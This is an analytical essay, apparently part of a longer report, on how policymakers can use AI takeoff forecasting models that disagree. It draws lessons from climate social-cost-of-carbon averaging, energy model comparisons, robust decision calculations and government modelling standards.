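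Short-term accuracy may not distinguish between views of takeoff. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, who predicted most benchmark results well but expected AI companies' revenue to be about half what it was. Those who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

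### Economic forecasts against data

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth are harder to score because most of any effect is still to come. Economists' ordinary growth forecasts have a reasonable record. The EIA buys its GDP projections from an outside company, and in EIA's review their average error was 0.8%, with 61% of them too high. But these projections cover a period when AI did little of the economy's work, so they can't show whether economists would foresee an AI boom.

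Some intermediate quantities can already be roughly checked. Acemoglu's inputs imply that businesses would profitably use AI for tasks worth 4.6% of the economy over ten years. Todd reports that AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, above the 4% most forecasters had expected. The two measures differ, since an assisted task may save little money and some tasks are worth more than others. But if each assisted task saved as much as Acemoglu assumed, his formula would give a productivity gain of 0.8%, more than the 0.66% he forecast for the whole decade. His assumption about how widely people would use AI therefore looks too low, whether or not his productivity forecast proves right.

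With its default settings, *GATE* predicts far more investment in AI than has occurred. Its planner immediately invests nearly $20 trillion a year, about 200 times the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. The model's more striking prediction, that growth exceeds 20% a year once AI automates 30% of tasks, remains untested. AI is still far from automating that share, so slow growth in 2026 is not evidence against the prediction.

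### Committing in advance

The AI Futures Project named several quantities to watch through the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo recalled that in the scenario, the leading company reached $55 billion in annualized revenue by then. Anthropic had already passed that figure by September, when it was earning around $65 billion.

Their prediction for time horizons is less clear. In a world moving at *AI 2027*'s speed, time horizons would reach about three working weeks (roughly 120 hours) by the end of 2026 according to the old timelines model, and about a working year (roughly 2,000 hours) according to the new one. Todd thinks his own forecast of six hours is on track, which is one-twentieth of even the old model's figure. The curve had matched METR's data well a year earlier, before its steep part began. Very long tasks are hard to measure, so some of the shortfall may come from the test.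 But the same forecasters now expect fully automated AI research in 2027, so their old headline forecast could turn out nearly right even though the curve that helped produce it was wrong.

A useful commitment names a quantity, who will measure it and when. It also specifies which result would change the model, and how. The AI Futures Project did most of the first part but not the second, so when METR's findings contradicted its August model, the forecasters had to work out afterwards what to change. The following examples, with invented thresholds, show what modellers could write down beforehand:

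| Model | Quantity and date | Result | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI takeoff | Growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index during 2027 | No faster than in 2026, although engineers' measured uplift has doubled | Make a shortage of experiment compute limit progress more |
| Slow economic growth | Share of work tasks that AI assists with at the end of 2027 | Above 15% | Raise the share of tasks that are profitable to automate |
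| Flat solar growth | Solar capacity added in 2027 | More than in 2025 | Replace flat additions with a growth rate estimated from past data |

The most useful quantities to compare with what happened are those for which rival models make different predictions. If a fast-takeoff model and a slow-takeoff model both predict a benchmark score of 90% next year, a score of 90% is no reason to prefer either. Measuring how much progress slows when researchers get fewer chips might help to choose between them.

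## How policymakers can use models that disagree

Better measurements may eventually show which takeoff model deserves more trust, but officials have to write budgets and rules before then. They can pick one model, average several, run several on the same inputs, or look for actions that make sense whichever model is right. Most experience with these approaches comes from energy and climate policy, where governments have dealt with conflicting models for decades.

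### Picking one model

Picking one model is quick and gives officials a single team to question, but the choice of model can then decide the policy without anyone noticing. US agencies faced this risk with the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm in dollars from each tonne emitted. In 2010, the climate model FUND put it at about $6, much lower than other models did, while its rival PAGE put it at about $30. A rule that cut emissions at $15 a tonne would have looked wasteful to an official who had picked FUND and worthwhile to one who had picked PAGE.

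Before then, agencies chose their own figures. According to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), the Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for harm within the United States in one rule and $7 in another, while the Department of Energy used a range from $0 to $20.

An organization that relies on one model should at least know how that model's results compare with those of others. In *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, Huntington (2021) describes a comparison from which US government economists learned that their model's estimate of the cost of reducing emissions was close to the average of ten models. They could then answer anyone who suspected them of using a conveniently low figure.

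### Averaging three climate models

The working group, which drew on twelve federal bodies, replaced the agencies' separate figures with an average of results from three integrated assessment models, DICE, PAGE and FUND. It ran all three with the same assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, the same five scenarios for population, output and emissions, and the same discount rates. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts shrink future losses to compare them with costs today. At 3%, a loss of $100 a century from now counts as about $5, and at 5% it counts as less than $1.

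Each model kept its own equations for how emissions warm the planet and how warming harms people. The table shows each model's average result across the five scenarios, in 2007 dollars per tonne emitted in 2010.

| Model | 5% discount rate | 3% discount rate | 2.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 9.0 | 28.3 | 42.2 |
| PAGE | 6.5 | 29.9 | 49.4 |
| FUND | −1.4 | 6.0 | 13.6 |
| **Equal-weight average** | **4.7** | **21.4** | **35.1** |

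The central official value was $21, which was not close to any of the three models' results. Leaving out FUND would have raised it to $29. Giving the models equal weight was itself a judgement that FUND deserved as much trust as DICE. The discount rate mattered even more, since lowering it from 5% to 2.5% raised the average more than sevenfold. Climate data can't settle which rate to use, because the choice depends partly on how much people today should sacrifice for people not yet born.

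Averaging limits the damage that one faulty model can do. If the near-division by zero in FUND's farming equation distorted its results, those results still made up only a third of the average. But an average can hide the risk of very bad outcomes, so the group also published a fourth value, $65, the 95th percentile of the simulated results at the 3% discount rate.

### Replacing the average with reviewed parts

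In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended an alternative to averaging the models. Its report, *Valuing Climate Damages*, found that the models differed because separate teams had made choices without coordinating. The average therefore didn't correspond to any considered view of the uncertainty. It would have been informative if the models had represented the main scientific views about the climate.

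The committee advised the government to build one framework from four modules: population, output and emissions; climate; damages; and discounting. Climate scientists could then review the climate module without having to judge the economics. The government would have to base each module on current science, describe its uncertainties, and let researchers inspect and modify the code.

The main risk, which the committee acknowledged, is that separate modules leave out feedbacks. For example, drought can make farms and power plants compete for the same water and raise the price of both food and electricity. This problem would be worse for AI, because takeoff is a feedback between AI's abilities and the research that improves them. Chip engineers could review the compute projections and economists could review the investment equations, but somebody would still have to review the feedback that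 connects them.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the modular design six years later. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $190, compared with the government's interim figure of $51. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% would alone have raised the old figure to $121, so about half of the dollar increase came from that change. The rest came from a new discounting method and updates to the other modules.

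The EPA still averaged three versions of the damage module. For a tonne emitted in 2030 at the 2% rate, they gave $233, $219 and $238, which looks like strong agreement. Two of the versions, DSCIM and GIVE, can be broken down by type of harm:

| Type of harm | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Labour productivity | $47 | not included |
| Energy use | −$4 | $10 |
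| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| **Total** | **$233** | **$219** |

The totals are close because large differences happen to offset each other. An official deciding whether to spend money protecting farms would get opposite advice from the two versions. Two takeoff models can similarly give the same date if one assumes fast software progress and a high threshold for automation, while the other assumes slow progress and a low threshold. Officials should therefore ask for the intermediate results as well as the date.

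### From $190 to no estimate at all

The next administration dropped the new estimate. Heritage Foundation analysts (2025) reported that DSCIM gives a much lower, and potentially negative, cost of carbon under assumptions they considered more reasonable, and concluded that regulators should not use the model. How much this test counts against DSCIM depends on how well the new assumptions are justified. Because the EPA averaged DSCIM's result with those of other models, discrediting DSCIM would not have removed most of the estimate. Even if DSCIM's estimate for 2030 were zero instead of $233, the average would be $152 instead of $230.

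The government dropped the estimate anyway. President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its documents by executive order. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) then told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it, because the uncertainties were "too great". In February 2026, Trump also revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* that this finding had triggered the legal requirement to regulate these gases. They expected court challenges to the repeal.

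Clark's memo lists real uncertainties, including future population, economic growth and technology. Clark also reasonably warns that a very uncertain dollar figure can mislead people when presented beside firmer ones. But an analysis that counts a rule's costs and omits its climate benefits gives the same answer as one that values those benefits at zero, and all three of the 2010 models gave averages above zero at the 3% rate. Officials who ignore takeoff forecasts are in a similar position. The AI Futures Project has made this point about people choosing careers.

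### Related models count for less

Before averaging its damage modules, the EPA checked whether they were independent. It found that the studies behind DSCIM and GIVE were not in the third module's final sample, and that DSCIM and GIVE shared only a model of coastal damage. Coastal damage accounts for $2 or $3 of the total, so the overlap hardly matters.

AI takeoff models would do much worse on this check. Davidson took his approach to compute requirements from Cotra, *GATE* took its automation gap from Davidson, and METR's eight-parameter model started from the AI Futures Model. Several of them also use Charles Jones's research equation. If that equation is wrong for AI, the models that use it will all be wrong in the same direction.

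A formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose n models are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of c, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent models. If the correlation is 0.8, they count as 1.2, so four of the five add almost nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models would count as no more than two independent ones.

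Nobody can calculate c for takeoff forecasts before takeoff happens, because the errors aren't known yet. But officials can list which equations and data the models share, group related models into families, and average within each family before averaging across families. Suppose three related models give a 50%, 45% and 40% chance of takeoff by some date, while an unrelated model gives 5%. The simple average is 35%. Treating the related models as one gives 25%. This method stops a model from gaining influence merely because people copied it, but the lower figure isn't automatically better, since the family may have the best equations.

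### How the Energy Modeling Forum compares models

Running models side by side can be useful even if nobody averages the results. Stanford University has hosted the Energy Modeling Forum for this purpose since 1976. In its publicity, the forum describes its purpose as "Modeling for Insights Not Numbers". For each study, it assembles a working group of modellers and people who use models to make policy. The group agrees on a question and a set of standard scenarios, each modelling team runs the scenarios in its own model, and the group then works out why the answers differ.

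In its first study, in 1977, the forum examined how much an energy shortage would reduce economic output in the long run. The group drew a simple curve showing how the loss depends on how easily businesses can replace energy with other inputs, and compared each model with it. Much of the disagreement between the models was about this ease of substitution, which is the same kind of quantity as the elasticity between research labour and compute in a takeoff model.

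Huntington thinks policymakers learn more by taking part in the forum's studies than from a briefing afterwards. He reports that some government participants changed how energy demand responds to price in their own models after discussing it. The studies were more successful when they gave a believable account of how something works than when they tried to anticipate how energy markets would develop.

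Teams given the same scenario may still use different inputs. *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (Schivley, Barone and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by running four open-source models of the US power system from one database and aligning choices such as how long each power plant lasts. It then tested every resulting mix of plants in the same simulation so that the costs were comparable. With the basic settings, total costs differed by only 0.2 to 0.3%.

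The teams got there after several rounds of corrections. They traced most of the remaining differences to mistakes in the data, settings they had not meant to differ, and small differences in how the models handled investment periods and retiring plants. An earlier comparison, *Promoting reproducibility and increased collaboration in electric sector capacity expansion models*, had traced differences to details such as how much charge a battery holds at the start and end of a simulated period. A policymaker reading the final reports would not find details like these.

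The close agreement is limited evidence that the models are right, though. All four calculate the cheapest mix, so they will all be wrong if power companies build something else.

### The same exercise for AI

A forum for takeoff models could start by having each team run its rivals' inputs. Suppose one team forecasts automated AI research in 2028 and another forecasts it in 2036. Swapping their inputs might give these invented dates:

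| | Fast team's inputs | Slow team's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast team's equations** | 2028 | 2033 |
| **Slow team's equations** | 2031 | 2036 |

Changing the inputs moves the date by five years and changing the equations moves it by three, whichever is changed first. Better measurements of the inputs could therefore settle the dispute about parameters, which accounts for five of the eight years, but would leave the structural dispute over the other three. Real results would rarely divide so neatly, because the effect of an input often depends on the equations.

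Swapping inputs is harder for AI than for power plants because the models don't have the same parameters. For example, METR's simpler model has no parameter for research taste, which the AI Futures Model requires. The organizers could instead fix quantities that every model should reproduce, such as the growth of training compute since 2024 and the current speed-up from AI, and let each team choose parameter values that match them. They would also have to agree on one milestone, since the models' definitions of takeoff differ so much.

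Huntington suggests that every climate model should report its response to the same simple carbon tax, so that users can quickly see how a new model compares with older ones. Takeoff modellers could report two standard tests:

- The number of AI researchers rises tenfold overnight, with no extra chips. How much faster does software improve?
- The supply of new chips stops in 2028. How many years does this add to takeoff?

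Officials could use the answers from these tests directly, because a government can restrict chips but can't choose the returns to software research. AI companies could run the same tests on their confidential data and publish only the results. Those results would reveal less than the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

### Choosing actions that hold up

Sometimes officials don't need to know which model is right. Suppose one model gives a 50% chance that takeoff will begin by the end of 2029 and another gives 5%. Preparing now would avert a loss of 100, in billions of dollars or any other unit, if takeoff does begin by then. Preparing costs 10 either way. If p is the probability of takeoff, preparing pays on average when

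p × 100 > 10

which means whenever p is above 10%.

The average of the two models' forecasts, 50% and 5%, is 27.5%. Another common way to combine probabilities is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Their geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 1/19, or 0.229, which converts back to a probability of 0.229/1.229, or about 19%. This is lower than the average because the geometric mean of the odds gives more weight to forecasts close to 0 or 100%. Both figures are well above 10%, so officials can prepare without deciding how to combine the models.

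They don't have to weight the models equally either. If the fast model gets a weight of w, preparing pays when

w × 50% + (1 − w) × 5% > 10%

This holds whenever w is above about 11%. Someone who is 85% confident in the slow model should still prepare.

That conclusion depends on the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile under both models if it costs less than 5 and under neither if it costs more than 50. If it costs between 19 and 27.5, it is worthwhile under the simple average but not under the geometric mean. Preparations may also fail. If they would avert only half of the loss, the fast model needs a weight of 33%, instead of 11%, to justify preparing.

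Acting wrongly can have costs of its own. Restrictions on AI development might delay useful medicines, and a government that prepares for a takeoff that doesn't come may find that nobody listens to its next warning. Let H be this extra harm, which occurs only if takeoff does not begin by the date. Preparing then pays when

p × 100 − 10 − (1 − p) × H > 0

| Extra harm from preparing wrongly (H) | Probability of takeoff needed | Weight the fast model needs |
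|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 18% | 29% |
| 25 | 28% | 51% |
| 50 | 40% | 78% |
| 80 | 50% | 100% |

The answer changes when H reaches about 24 with equal weights, or about 11 with the geometric mean. An official who thinks H is around 5 gets the same answer from both methods and can stop arguing about models. If the official thinks H is around 20, the methods give different answers, and the official should study H more closely before commissioning another forecast, because the harm from a policy is often easier to study than the date of takeoff.

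Officials can also split a policy into parts. Suppose that training inspectors and collecting data from AI companies would cost 1 and avert a loss of 25. Those steps are worth taking at any probability above 4%, and so even at the slow model's probability. Strict limits on training runs might have an H of 50. The government could draft them now but bring them into force only if a measurement chosen in advance crosses a threshold. In 1981, Rath-Nagel and Voss similarly recommended using energy models to look for next steps that nobody would regret.

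### Putting experts beside superforecasters

The two probabilities could also come from people. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

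With a threshold of 10%, policymakers would prepare if they used the experts' forecast or the average of 14%, but not if they used the superforecasters' forecast. Survey respondents also said how new evidence would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would become 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, which would remove most of their disagreement about speed.

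It would not remove the disagreement about consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters thought physical barriers and human intervention would prevent such events.

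If the loss in the worked example occurs only when one of these events does, 18% and 0.5% replace the models' 50% and 5%. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the experts get more than 54% of the weight. A government could therefore spend years refining its estimates of takeoff dates and still be unable to decide whether to prepare, because its advisers disagree about what takeoff would do.

Eighteen people are too few to represent either experts or superforecasters, and some of their answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more. The survey also predates the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Todd's scoring gives some reason to trust the experts more on speed, since superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts did. It gives much less reason to trust them on disasters, where neither group has a comparable record.

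### Objections to robust choice

One objection is that looking for robust actions encourages delay, because gathering more evidence is cheap and offends nobody, so it always seems robust. To test this with the example, suppose that officials will learn for certain in a year which model is right, and that each model now has a 50% chance of being right. Preparing today is worth 27.5 − 10, or 17.5 on average. If officials wait and prepare only if the fast model is right, and the late start still averts 90% of the loss, waiting is worth 0.5 × (45 − 10), which is also 17.5.

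Even with a perfect test, waiting is better only if the delay loses less than a tenth of the protection. Real evidence will be less conclusive, which makes waiting less worthwhile. The objection is fair against officials who never calculate how much protection they lose by waiting, but a robust choice can be to act immediately.

Another objection is that the method hides value judgements. Somebody has to decide whether the loss should be 100, whether it includes harm to people in other countries, and how it compares with the benefits of faster medical research. An advocate can also make almost any precaution look worthwhile by raising the loss. Raising it from 100 to 1,000, for example, makes preparing worthwhile at a probability of just 1%.

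Averaging models doesn't avoid these judgements either. The discount rate strongly affected the social cost of carbon, and most people who saw the $190 figure never saw the rate. Officials can at least publish the table of gains and losses, and rerun the calculation with figures from people who disagree with them. If the result stays the same, they don't have to settle the argument about values. If it changes, politicians should make the decision openly instead of leaving it to the modellers. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still chooses which models and losses go into the table.

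### Rules for official models

Some governments have rules that cover much of this. In the UK, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) sets out how civil servants should check their analysis. The first edition followed a review of government modelling led by Nicholas Macpherson. The 2025 edition adds guidance on publishing models, on working with outside groups, and on "black box" models whose inner workings users can't see.

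The book requires independent checking of all analysis, in proportion to the risk. New methods, complicated calculations and large effects on the public all call for more checking, and a takeoff model would have all three. A model needs less checking if it is only one part of the evidence. The book also separates verification, which establishes whether a model meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether it suits its purpose. Verification should catch a fault like the one in the speed-up formula of the *AI 2027* timelines model. Validation would include deciding whether that model's superexponential curve was a sensible basis for policy.

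The most useful requirement may be the assumptions log. For each assumption, the log should record how much it affects the result, how reliable it is, who made it, when and why, and who approved it. If IIASA's energy team had kept one, Keepin would not have had to reconstruct the team's choices with a calculator. However, an independent checker can confirm that a log is complete and still not know whether a guess in it about research taste is right.

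During the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments were relying on models of a new disease, 22 researchers offered broader advice in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer et al., 2020). They called for predictions to be "transparent and humble". According to the summary in the STEPS Centre's *A manifesto for models*, modellers should question their assumptions, not let a complicated model make them overconfident, consider how their framing of a problem shapes the answer, give no more decimal places than the evidence supports, and admit what they don't know.

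The warning about complexity applies to takeoff models with dozens of parameters, because each addition can make a model more realistic but its behaviour harder to explain. Ben Golub raised a similar concern in the review of *GATE* that Epoch AI commissioned. Golub admired the model but still lacked a summary of its central idea clear enough to give a colleague on the walk to the parking lot, and a minister will need one at least that short.

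### Questions to put to any modeller

- What is your main result in two sentences, and what does a one-page calculation give without the model?
- Which three inputs change that result most, and where did you get each of them?
- Which inputs did you choose or revise after seeing the result?
- Which equation would someone with the opposite forecast replace, and what happens to your date if you replace it?
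- Which other models did you borrow equations or numbers from?
- Who outside your team has run the model, and what did they find?
- What has it got wrong so far, and what result in the next year would make you change it?
- How far would your probability have to move before we should make a different decision?
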